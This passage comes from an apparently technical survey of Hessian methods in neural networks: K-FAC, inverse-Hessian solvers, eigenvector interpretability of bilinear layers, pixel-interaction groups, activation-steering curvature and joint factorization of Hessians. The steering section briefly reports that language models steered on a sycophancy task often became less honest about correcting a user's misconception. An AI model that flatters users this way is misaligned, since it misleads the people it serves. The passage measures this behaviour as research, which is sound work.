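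The approximation is good if a and g vary independently. Suppose half the examples have a = 1 and g = 0, and the other half have a = 0 and g = 1. The true average of a²g² is zero, but K-FAC gives ½ × ½ = ¼. K-FAC can therefore assign curvature to a combination of input and gradient that no example produces, which is a particular risk when different classes use different directions. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes that K-FAC is exact for deep linear networks with a Gaussian likelihood (squared error).

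K-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton term, so its matrix has no negative eigenvalues with the usual losses. However, Cai and colleagues found persistent negative curvature in all of their language-model training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters.

K-FAC also omits the coupling between layers. Granziol and Juarev tested how much this coupling matters in the true loss Hessian. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated the product with the vector's entries set to zero for every layer but one, and compared the two results within that layer. In a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the relative difference averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. For random vectors, a layer's own contribution should be nearly perpendicular to that of the other layers, so the squares of these two numbers should add up to about 1, as they do. This implies that only about a tenth of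 the squared length came from the layer itself.

The same test on a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter coding model gave 1.21 and 0.004. Granziol and Juarev interpret this as even stronger coupling, but the squares of the two values add up to almost 1.5. Independent numerical errors in the two products would produce values like these, so the Qwen result is better evidence.

Ilin, by contrast, plotted small pieces of OPT-125M's Hessian, up to 1,800 parameters at a time, and concluded that the Hessian is approximately diagonal. Both observations can be true. Suppose every diagonal entry is 1 and each row has a million other entries of 0.01 with random signs. The matrix looks diagonal in a plot, but when it is multiplied by a vector of random +1s and −1s, the small entries in a row typically add up to about 10 in magnitude, ten times the diagonal contribution.

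### Inverse-Hessian products

Some applications need the inverse of the Hessian H. Newton's method multiplies this inverse by the gradient to choose a step, and influence functions use it to estimate how removing a training example would change a model. The usual approach solves Hx = b through repeated Hessian-vector products, but it can take very many products when H has both large and tiny eigenvalues.

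*The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert* (Rahimi, 2026) gives an exact alternative for networks whose layers form a chain. Since H is usually singular, the method solves (H + εI)x = b, where ε is a small damping constant. It adds two sets of unknowns for each layer. One describes how a change x in the parameters alters the layer's activations, and the other describes how it alters the gradients that flow back through the layer. Each of these depends directly only on neighbouring layers, so grouping the unknowns by layer gives a larger system whose only nonzero blocks are on the diagonal and next to it. One sweep through the layers in each direction solves this system.

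For L layers with at most p parameters and a activations each, the time grows as L max(a, p)³ and the storage as L max(a, p)². Forming and inverting the full matrix would take on the order of L³p³ operations and L²p² storage. With 1,000 layers, each with 100 parameters and at most 100 activations, the number of operations falls from about 10¹⁵ to 10⁹. The savings are much smaller for wide layers. In Kühn and Rosenow's network, the block for the first layer alone would take 1.2 terabytes. Rahimi warns that the elimination step is prone to numerical instability and suggests using a standard solver for banded systems instead.

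Unlike K-FAC, this method keeps the coupling between layers and the output-curvature term. An inverse could also help find the eigenvalues that Lanczos resolves worst, because inverting a matrix makes the eigenvalues nearest zero the largest in magnitude. Running Lanczos on (H + εI)⁻¹ would first find the eigenvalues of H closest to −ε, including those near zero when ε is small.

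## Finding important input directions for one chosen output

An output's Hessian can have thousands of rows, but people usually want to use it to answer a simple question, such as which patterns in an image make a network classify it as a "5". The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give an exact answer for one unusual kind of layer, and an approximate answer near a chosen point for other networks.

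### From a score to a few directions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a scalar score, such as one logit, the difference between two logits, or the component of a layer's output along some direction.
2. Choose input space or the activation space of a layer, and compute the score's Hessian at a point x.
3. Find the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and sort them by the magnitude of their eigenvalues.
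4. Keep the first few and check how well they reproduce the score.
5. Interpret each one, for example by drawing it as an image or by looking at the examples that lie furthest along it.

In terms of the eigenvectors, the Taylor expansion of a score s is

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g·δ + ½ Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·δ)²

where g is the gradient at x. Curvature enters through the square of the distance moved along each direction. If λ = 4, a step of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the score and a step of 0.2 adds 0.08. A step the opposite way adds the same amount. Relative to the straight-line prediction, a positive eigenvalue therefore raises the score both ways, and a negative one lowers it both ways. The sign of the eigenvector itself means nothing, since v and −v have the same eigenvalue and software may return either. Only the gradient term distinguishes forwards from backwards.

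Keeping the largest eigenvalues gives the best approximation to the matrix for a given number of directions, but not always the best approximation to the score. Suppose inputs typically move 3 units along a direction with eigenvalue 1, and 0.5 units along a direction with eigenvalue 5. The first direction then contributes 4.5 to the score and the second about 0.6.

The choice of score also affects what the directions mean. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained a one-layer language model on short children's stories and decomposed its score for the word "swim". At first, the eigenvectors responded to grammatical contexts that would suit any verb. The researchers then subtracted the average score of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". After this change, one positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector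 responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles.

### Bilinear layers

In most networks the Hessian changes from one input to the next. A bilinear layer is an exception. Many current language models use gated linear units, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, after passing one of them (the gate) through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function. Hidden unit j computes (wⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x), where wⱼ and rⱼ are weight vectors, and the score adds up the units with weights pⱼ:

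s(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ (wⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x)

In matrix form, each product is xᵀwⱼrⱼᵀx. This is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xᵀrⱼwⱼᵀx. Averaging the two expressions gives a symmetric matrix:

s(x) = xᵀQx, with Q = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ (wⱼrⱼᵀ + rⱼwⱼᵀ)

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q the interaction matrix, because its entries are the weights on products of pairs of inputs. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feed-forward network or layer.) The Hessian of s is 2Q at every x, so one can compute it from the weights without running the network on any data. If λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Q, then

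s(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

This is exact for inputs of any size. If the weighted sums also include constants, the same algebra works with a 1 appended to x. The extra row and column of Q then hold the linear and constant terms.

The simplest example is s = x₁x₂, with one hidden unit, w = (1,0) and r = (0,1). Q has ½ in both off-diagonal positions, and its eigenvalues are ½ along (1,1) and −½ along (1,−1). The decomposition is the identity

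x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The two squares are equal and cancel if only one input is active, but the positive term is larger if both are active with the same sign. A computation that requires two inputs to be active at once should therefore produce a positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size.

Any bilinear unit is a difference of two squares in the same way, with w + r and w − r in place of (1,1) and (1,−1). So a bilinear layer is a one-hidden-layer network with the activation φ(t) = t², whose second derivative is 2 everywhere.

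### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues tested the decomposition on MNIST (28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). Their network multiplies the pixels by an embedding matrix, applies one bilinear layer and outputs ten logits. Because the embedding is linear, every eigenvector corresponds to a picture with positive and negative regions.

For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The two leading positive eigenvectors for 5 matched its horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched its bottom segment. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret, but generally matched evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right instead of a horizontal stroke. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors mostly matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. A quadratic term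 suits edges well because (v·x)² is large when the image is bright on only one side of the edge, whichever side that is.

Interpreting an eigenvector in isolation can be misleading. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images with the highest values for the leading positive eigenvector of digit 1 were all 4s. The leading negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so the two contributions probably cancel. In the later paper, a badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive contributions to the logits for 5, 6 and 8. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors of class 5 subtracted the least.

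A few directions are enough for classification. In the earlier experiments, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit in a 300-dimensional model reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. Pearce and colleagues also report that the top eigenvectors are similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between models of the same size. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The eigenvectors are less similar between models of very different sizes. The best matches between a 30-dimensional and a 300-dimensional model had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, though some still looked alike.

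Regularization during training affects both the eigenvectors and the effective rank, so low effective rank is partly a result of training choices and not only of the task. Without added noise in the training images, the eigenvectors contained isolated pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues estimated the effective rank, or number of important eigenvalues, as (Σ|λᵢ|)²/Σλᵢ², which equals n when n eigenvalues have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced this number. They report in the appendix that input noise increased it, although in the main text they describe noise as lowering the rank.

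They also used the eigenvectors to build patterns that cause misclassification. Eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding one to an image can raise several logits at once. To avoid this, the researchers took the ten leading positive eigenvectors for each digit they used and calculated a pattern whose dot product is 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with all the others. The pattern for a 3 doesn't look like a 3, but adding it to test images lowered accuracy much more than adding the same pixels in random order, and many of the misclassified images were classified as 3s. The researchers computed the pattern from the weights alone, without optimizing it on any image.

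### A known labelling rule

Whether a picture looks like a digit is partly a matter of judgement, so Pearce and colleagues also used a task where the correct answer is known. It comes from Stephen Casper's 2023 interpretability challenge, which was to recover a labelling rule from a trained network. An image is labelled "true" if it closely resembles one particular image of a 1 or that image's negative, with dark and light swapped, and "false" otherwise.

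The decomposition of the "true" logit minus the "false" logit consistently had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the target image. The other eigenvalues were close to zero and disappeared with stronger regularization. A single direction v can represent both halves of the rule because v·x is squared, which gives the same large positive value for the target and its negative. The network also needed constants in its weighted sums to represent the threshold between "true" and "false".

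The test shows that the eigenvectors can reveal a rule that the researchers did not build into the analysis. It is also a favourable case, because one squared term computes almost exactly the similarity to an image or its negative, and because Pearce and colleagues trained a new bilinear network on the task, since their method does not work on the architecture of the original challenge.

### A negation circuit in a language model

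Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find output directions in a deep language model, because the output of a middle layer has no ready-made directions like those for the ten digits. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of learned directions, called features. They trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear layers and 33 million parameters on the children's stories. In one layer they found two features that become active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely, and the other makes negative words more likely. The two features point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

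The researchers expressed the interaction matrix of the first feature in terms of the layer's input features. Input features that promote negative words interacted strongly with features for negation words, but features of the same kind interacted little with each other. The output feature activates only when both kinds are present, so an expectation of "bad" combined with "not" becomes an expectation of "good". The matrix has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66, which is the pattern for the product x₁x₂.

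The two eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's true activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature was active. They therefore account for about 58 percent of the variance in the active cases (0.76 squared). Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested features more broadly in three models of up to 335 million parameters. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features.

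These figures depend heavily on the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights stayed the same, so the low rank depends on the chosen output directions as well as the layer.

Eigenvectors of one matrix are also perpendicular, but the concepts in a language model need not be, so a single eigenvector may combine unrelated contexts. In the "swim" example, the leading positive eigenvector responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to phrases about putting on clothes, which can precede "swimsuit".

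Stacking bilinear layers makes the decomposition harder to use. One can treat each eigenvector of the last layer as an output direction of the layer before it and decompose again, but with 300 dimensions, two layers already give 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per logit. With two layers, the score also contains products of four inputs, so it is no longer quadratic and its Hessian again depends on x.

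### Ordinary activation functions

For an ordinary gated unit (w·x)σ(r·x), with activation function σ, the Hessian is

σ′(r·x)(wrᵀ + rwᵀ) + (w·x)σ″(r·x)rrᵀ

If σ is the identity, this Hessian is the constant matrix of a bilinear unit. Otherwise, σ′ makes the strength of the interaction depend on the input, and the second term adds curvature along r that also depends on the input. Higher derivatives are also nonzero, so the Hessian at one point describes the function only nearby. With ReLU as σ, the second term is zero almost everywhere, but the first remains for active units because the unit still multiplies two functions of the input. A plain ReLU layer has no curvature except at its corners, so there is no curvature to decompose elsewhere.

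One response is to build models with bilinear layers or convert existing models to use them. This seems to raise the loss only slightly. Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for a bilinear language model. A model with SwiGLU, a common gated unit, reached 1.321 with the same training data and 1.336 with the same training time. They also converted TinyLlama, a pretrained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the activation function during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a model given the same further training without the change.

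The performance gap can look larger on other tasks. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, found that bilinear layers had a test loss of 0.143 on digits, compared with 0.068 for layers with a GELU gate, although accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. They propose a gate function that reduced the loss to 0.083. The most important eigenvectors calculated from the weights of a network with this gate had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. However, the interaction matrix leaves out the gate function, so the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the outputs exactly.

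Another response is to fit a quadratic function to an existing network. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive the best quadratic approximation for Gaussian inputs. By Stein's lemma, the matrix of this quadratic is half the network's average Hessian over the Gaussian, and therefore half the SmoothHess matrix at the mean of the data, with noise as broad as the data. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on digits, their approximation explained over 95 percent of the output variance. The exact formula required too much computation for realistic digit data, so they fitted the quadratic to standard Gaussian inputs and then fine-tuned it on samples that imitate the digits.

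The 95 percent figure could come from the shape of the activation function, so it doesn't show that the network relies on only a few interactions. For a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the best straight line explains 73 percent of the variance and the best quadratic explains 97 percent.

On an unmodified network, the procedure usually uses Hessian-vector products near one activation. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes each product as a linear measurement of the unknown Hessian, so a few well-chosen vectors may be enough to estimate it if it has a simple structure.

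### Groups of interacting pixels

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use individual entries of a logit's input Hessian instead of its eigenvectors. An eigenvector usually involves every pixel, whereas an off-diagonal entry shows directly that two pixels interact. Their method builds groups of pixels as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and their parts.
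2. Choose a starting pixel in a region with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores pixels by adding up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one.
3. Compute the starting pixel's row of the Hessian, which takes one Hessian-vector product, and add the pixels whose entries exceed 0.5.
4. Repeat from the pixels just added until the group reaches a limit, which is 2,000 for ImageNet photographs.
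5. Start again in another region until there are five groups.

Because the networks use ReLU, the researchers replace it with a smooth function when computing the Hessian. They tried SoftPlus, but it gave noisy interactions. The threshold applies to the signed Hessian entry, so a pair of pixels with a strongly negative interaction does not count.

Mehrotra and colleagues warn that saturation can hide interactions. Where a logit has levelled off, small changes to the input have little effect, and the first and second derivatives both shrink towards zero. For example, the mixed second derivative of tanh(x₁x₂) is 1 at (0,0). At (3,3), the output is almost exactly 1 and the mixed derivative is about −0.000001. The local Hessian there shows little sign of the interaction, even though setting either input to zero would reduce the output to 0.

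For this reason, Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only to form the groups. They score each group by adding up gradients along a path from a reference image, which passes through points where the logit has not yet levelled off. This solves only part of the problem, because they still compute the Hessian at the original image. If saturation keeps a pixel out of every group, the later scoring cannot add it to one.

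The researchers tested their highlighted pixels by replacing them with values estimated from the surrounding pixels and measuring how much accuracy fell. On four networks and two datasets, H-Sets had the best score in all eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.05. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the Hessian. In a test on one network, changing the interaction threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly affected the score. Starting from random pixels in the same regions had a much larger effect, lowering the score for a ResNet on ImageNet from 0.26 to 0.17, below the 0.23 of Integrated Gradients alone. The method therefore seems to need a good starting pixel, which comes from first derivatives.

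The regions do not force the result to follow an object's outline. When Mehrotra and colleagues applied the method to a digit classifier trained on images with a small patch that correlates with the label, it highlighted the patch. The method's slowness is a bigger limitation. On ImageNet, it took 16 to 46 seconds per image, compared with at most 0.25 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### The steering Hessian

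*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) applies the procedure to the activations of language models. It studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations at one layer. Usually, v is the average difference in activations between texts that show a behaviour and paired texts that don't. Steering this way is often unreliable and can even produce the opposite behaviour.

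Their score is a loss, the negative log-probability that the steered model's first new token is a chosen one, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to v, averaged over 12 prompts. Since v shifts the activation, this is the loss's Hessian in activation space, multiplied by the square of the steering strength. They test Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions. The researchers estimate eigenvectors with 40 steps of Lanczos iteration, approximating the Hessian-vector products with differences between gradients. They call the 15 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in magnitude "sharp" and subtract from the steering vector its components along them.

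For each model and task, they calculated the condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue in magnitude) at three layers, from earlier to later.

| Model | Sentiment | Sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63, 50, 70 | 181, 71, 250 | 51, 148, 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94, 58, 1,279 | 765, 372, 3,727 | 504, 196, 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 465, 75, 880 | 218, 220, 121 | 1,242, 358, 450 |

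The curvature is clearly uneven across directions, but there is no obvious cutoff after the fifteenth. Across all the tests, the largest eigenvalue was typically only four times the sixteenth.

The sharp directions accounted for 1 to 5 percent of the steering vector's squared length, yet removing them improved the models' generated text. On sentiment and sycophancy, the corrected vector did better than the original in all 19 combinations of model and layer. In one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 200 responses per test, the gains on sycophancy ranged from 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. For toxicity, the researchers measured only the first token.

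A steering vector that improves on the original may still be no better than no steering. The sycophancy task measures whether a model corrects a user's misconception, and the original vector often made the models less honest. In one layer of Llama, removing five directions gave the best honesty score, 0.765, but this only matched the unsteered model. Removing 25 gave 0.698, which was worse than the original vector.

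Azizi and colleagues also steered with only the sharp component, scaled up. On the three tasks, the unwanted first token was more probable than the wanted one for 53 to 100 percent of inputs, and they conclude that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. However, random directions gave rates of 60 to 86 percent in most of their tests. As they define it, the measure compares the two tokens' probabilities without subtracting the values for the unsteered model, so an input counts as reversed even if the unwanted token was already more probable before steering. The generation results are stronger evidence that the sharp directions matter.

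#### What kind of curvature it is

Because the score is a loss, its Hessian splits into a Gauss-Newton term and an output-curvature term. Azizi and colleagues state that the Gauss-Newton term typically dominates, but they argue this from the formula and do not report the size of each term. If they are right, the sharp directions are mainly those along which the logits change fastest, even if the logits change linearly along them. They also use first derivatives to explain why steering is unreliable, arguing that the later layers amplify these directions by different amounts for different inputs.

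The small number of prompts would then also limit the rank. If ten tokens had nearly all the probability for each of the 12 prompts, at most about 108 of the several thousand directions could be strongly curved. Much of the apparent flatness could come from this limit, and some of the flat directions might become strongly curved with new prompts.

#### Whether 40 steps can resolve the flat directions

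Azizi and colleagues also study the 15 directions with eigenvalues closest to zero, which they call flat. Forty Lanczos steps are probably too few for these directions, since Lanczos is least accurate near zero. In a check on one layer of Qwen, the condition number rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80, because longer runs found smaller eigenvalues. The condition numbers in the table are therefore best read as lower bounds. In the same check, the share of the steering vector in the sharp directions was 4.61 percent with 40 steps and 4.78 percent with 60 or more, so the sharp directions had nearly converged by 40 steps.

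An approximate eigenvector can also look flat when it isn't. Suppose a function has curvature 1 along one axis and −1 along another. Halfway between the axes, these cancel and the measured curvature is zero, even though neither axis is flat. This cannot happen if the Gauss-Newton term accounts for all the curvature, since it has no negative eigenvalues. One could check for this by applying the Hessian to each supposedly flat vector and seeing whether the result is close to zero.

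Steering along the flat directions had mixed results. At the best of the three layers, the rate of unwanted first tokens ranged from 0 percent for sentiment in Qwen to 66 percent for toxicity in Mistral. If thousands of directions are nearly flat, the 15 that Lanczos returns also depend on its random starting vector, so another run could give a different set.

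## Recovering directions shared by several outputs

The eigenvectors of a single Hessian are perpendicular, so they usually mix a network's hidden directions. Other outputs bend along the same hidden directions by different amounts, so comparing their Hessians can separate those directions. How well this works depends on how one combines the Hessians. The main options are a weighted sum, a sum of squares, a singular value decomposition and a joint factorization.

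The two-unit network from the first section makes them easy to compare. Its hidden weight vectors are w₁ = (1,0) and w₂ = (1,1), and φ″ equals 1 for both units. One output adds the units with weights 1 and 1, as before, and another adds them with weights 1 and 2. Their Hessians are

H₁ = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (2,1) and (1,1)

H₂ = w₁w₁ᵀ + 2w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (3,2) and (2,2)

The main eigenvector of H₁ is close to (1, 0.62) and that of H₂ is close to (1, 0.78). Neither matrix has w₁ or w₂ as an eigenvector.

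### Weighted sums and principal Hessian directions

A weighted sum of Hessians is the Hessian of the same weighted sum of outputs, the projected Hessian of earlier sections. It keeps the sign of the curvature and takes little compute because it requires differentiating only a single number. However, curvature of opposite sign can cancel, and the eigenvectors of the sum are still perpendicular. The main eigenvector of H₁ + H₂ is close to (1, 0.72), which is another mixture.

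Some weighted sums isolate a single hidden unit. For example, H₂ − H₁ equals w₂w₂ᵀ, and 2H₁ − H₂ equals w₁w₁ᵀ. The weights for such sums are hard to find without already knowing the hidden units.

Averaging one output's Hessian over many inputs is also a weighted sum, and its terms can cancel completely. The function (w·x)³ has the Hessian 6(w·x)wwᵀ, which is positive along w where w·x > 0 and negative where w·x < 0. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the average over their distribution is exactly zero, even though the function curves along w at almost every input.

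Statisticians have used average Hessians since the early 1990s. Li (1992), in *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction*, wanted to choose which views of a dataset with many variables are worth plotting. Li defined principal Hessian directions as the main axes along which the regression surface, meaning the average outcome y at each input x, is most curved overall. Because the data contain only values and no derivatives, Li estimated the average Hessian with Stein's lemma. For Gaussian inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, *Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis* (2007) gives the formula as

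H̄ = Σ⁻¹ E[(y − E[y])(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

The expectation is positive along a direction if outcomes tend to be above average when the input is far from its mean on either side, as on a surface that curves upwards. For y = x² and a single standard Gaussian input, the formula gives E[x⁴] − E[x²] = 3 − 1 = 2, the correct second derivative. For y = x³ it gives E[x⁵] − E[x³] = 0, because the positive and negative values of the second derivative, 6x, cancel on average.

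The principal Hessian directions are the eigenvectors of H̄Σ. Multiplying by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary widely, so a gently curved direction can rank above a sharply curved one if the data vary more along it. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021), a tutorial, states that the leading eigenvectors form a basis for all the directions on which the outcome depends. This fails for the cube, whose average Hessian is zero.

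First derivatives can recover directions that the average Hessian misses. The gradient of (w·x)³ is 3(w·x)²w, whose average is a positive multiple of w. For Gaussian inputs, the average gradient equals the slope of an ordinary linear regression, so a regression finds this direction. The reverse holds for (w·x)², whose average gradient is zero and whose average Hessian is 2wwᵀ.

### Sums of squares

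Squaring each Hessian before adding prevents cancellation. For any direction v,

vᵀ(Σₖ Hₖ²)v = Σₖ ‖Hₖv‖²

Every term on the right is zero or positive. For the cube, the squared Hessian is 36(w·x)²‖w‖²wwᵀ, and its average over Gaussian inputs is a positive multiple of wwᵀ.

The sum of squares Σₖ Hₖ² is zero along v only if every Hessian maps v to zero. Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues therefore span exactly the subspace in which at least one output has curvature. This makes the sum useful for discarding irrelevant dimensions before an analysis that takes more compute. If the weights cₖ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (Σₖ cₖHₖ)² equals Σₖ Hₖ². One can therefore estimate the sum by averaging the squares of random projected Hessians, without computing a separate Hessian for each of a language model's many thousands of tokens.

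Squaring loses the sign of the curvature and the information about which output it belongs to. It also exaggerates differences in scale, because an output with ten times the curvature contributes a hundred times as much. The result is still one symmetric matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors. In the example, the sum of squares finds the right plane but not the two directions within it, because its main eigenvector is close to (1, 0.74).

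### Singular value decomposition of the flattened stack

One can also flatten each output's d × d Hessian into a column of d² numbers, put the K columns side by side, and take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the resulting matrix. The SVD breaks this matrix into rank-one pieces of decreasing size. Each piece consists of a column, which can be reshaped into a d × d matrix, and a list of K coefficients. The reshaped matrix is a pattern of curvature, and the coefficients are the amounts of that pattern in each output's Hessian.

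This keeps the signs and the identity of the outputs. The number of nonzero singular values equals the number of independent patterns, which in a one-hidden-layer network cannot exceed the number of hidden units. The example has two such patterns, with singular values of 5.28 and 0.33.

Each pattern usually combines several directions. In the example, the leading pattern is proportional to H₁ + 1.74H₂, which contains both hidden units and has rank two. The SVD makes its columns perpendicular, but w₁w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ, written as columns, have dot product (w₁·w₂)² = 1, so they are not perpendicular. The SVD therefore recovers the space of matrices that the hidden units span, but its basis mixes the units instead of separating them.

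Another way to flatten the stack is to place the Hessians side by side in a d × Kd matrix. The left singular vectors of this matrix are the eigenvectors of Σₖ Hₖ². They are directions rather than patterns, and they have all the limitations of the sum of squares.

### Joint factorization

A joint factorization requires every pattern to be a single direction:

Hₖ ≈ Σⱼ aₖⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ

The unit vectors uⱼ are the same for every output, and only the coefficients aₖⱼ differ. Since the vectors do not have to be perpendicular, they can match the hidden directions themselves. The coefficients keep the sign and amount of each output's curvature along each direction. The order of the directions remains undetermined, as does the sign of each vector, because uuᵀ is the same for u and −u.

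This extra detail makes the problem harder. One must choose the number of directions in advance, and the fit usually has many local minima, whereas an eigendecomposition or SVD has a standard solution method. The data may also fail to determine the directions, as always happens with a single matrix. For example, H₁ equals w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ, but it also equals ½ppᵀ + ½qqᵀ with p = (2,1) and q = (0,1), and infinitely many other pairs work too. The scaled eigenvectors are the perpendicular pair, so they cannot match both hidden directions, which are 45 degrees apart.

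The second Hessian rules out p and q. In any combination of ppᵀ and qqᵀ, the upper-left entry is twice the off-diagonal entry, but in H₂ these entries are 3 and 2. To find the pair that works for both matrices, one can multiply H₁ by the inverse of H₂. The product H₁H₂⁻¹ has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). It isn't symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular, and they are exactly w₁ and w₂:

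H₁H₂⁻¹w₁ = w₁ and H₁H₂⁻¹w₂ = 0.5w₂

The eigenvalues are the ratios of the coefficients in the two Hessians. The first unit has a coefficient of 1 in both, and the second has 1 in H₁ and 2 in H₂.

To see why this works, let W be the matrix with the hidden directions as its columns, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices of the coefficients. Then H₁ = WD₁Wᵀ and H₂ = WD₂Wᵀ, so

H₁H₂⁻¹ = WD₁D₂⁻¹W⁻¹

This is an eigendecomposition with the columns of W as eigenvectors. Recovering those columns requires as many hidden units as dimensions, linearly independent weight vectors, no zero coefficients in H₂, and a different ratio for each unit. If H₂ were 2H₁, the product would be half the identity matrix and every vector would be an eigenvector. A second output that uses the hidden units in the same proportions as the first therefore adds no information about their directions.

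The order of multiplication matters. H₂⁻¹H₁ has the same eigenvalues as H₁H₂⁻¹, but its eigenvectors are (1,−1) and (0,1), each perpendicular to one of the hidden directions. Software that solves the generalized eigenvalue problem H₁v = λH₂v returns these vectors. Multiplying them by H₂ gives (1,0) and (2,2), which point along w₁ and w₂.

Geometrically, the same calculation changes coordinates so that H₁ becomes the identity matrix, which makes the two hidden directions perpendicular. An ordinary eigendecomposition of H₂ in the new coordinates then finds them, and reversing the change of coordinates gives w₁ and w₂. The initial change of coordinates, called whitening, also appears in methods that use many Hessians.

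### When there are more hidden units than dimensions

The feed-forward layers of transformers have more hidden units than inputs, so W is not square and has no inverse. Two Hessians are then not enough to recover the shared directions, but a larger collection can be.

Fornasier and several co-authors have worked out when Hessians determine a network's weights. Their approach starts from the space of matrices that the SVD finds. In a one-hidden-layer network, every Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. If the sampled Hessians vary enough to span the space of all such sums, finding the hidden directions means searching that space for rank-one matrices.

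In the two-dimensional example, one can do the search by hand. Every weighted sum of H₁ and H₂ has an off-diagonal entry equal to its lower-right entry. For a rank-one matrix uuᵀ, these entries are u₁u₂ and u₂², which are equal only if u₂ = 0 or u₁ = u₂. So, up to scaling, the only rank-one matrices in the span are w₁w₁ᵀ and w₂w₂ᵀ.

A third hidden unit would make this impossible. Symmetric 2 × 2 matrices have only three independent entries, so three different rank-one matrices would span all of them. The span would then contain uuᵀ for every u and would not distinguish the true directions. In d dimensions, symmetric matrices have d(d+1)/2 independent entries, which leaves room for more hidden units. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) puts the limit for any method based on second derivatives at about d²/2 hidden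 units, or around 2,000 for 64 inputs.

#### Searching for rank-one matrices

In *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019) search the span for the matrix M with the largest eigenvalue in magnitude, among matrices whose squared entries sum to at most 1. For a symmetric matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue can reach 1 or −1 only if all the others are zero, which makes M rank-one. An earlier version of this method covered one-hidden-layer networks with at most as many hidden units as inputs, and it first used whitening to make the hidden directions nearly perpendicular.

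The later form searches over vectors instead of matrices, which takes less computation. Let P be the operation that projects a matrix onto the span. For a unit vector u, the length of P(uuᵀ) is 1 if uuᵀ lies in the span and less than 1 otherwise. The subspace power method looks for vectors that maximize this length:

1. Start from a random unit vector u.
2. Replace u with u + 2γP(uuᵀ)u, where γ is a step size, and rescale the result to length 1.
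3. Repeat until u stops changing.
4. Start again from other random vectors until all the directions have appeared.

If every direction is equally likely to appear, finding all m of them takes on the order of m log m starts.

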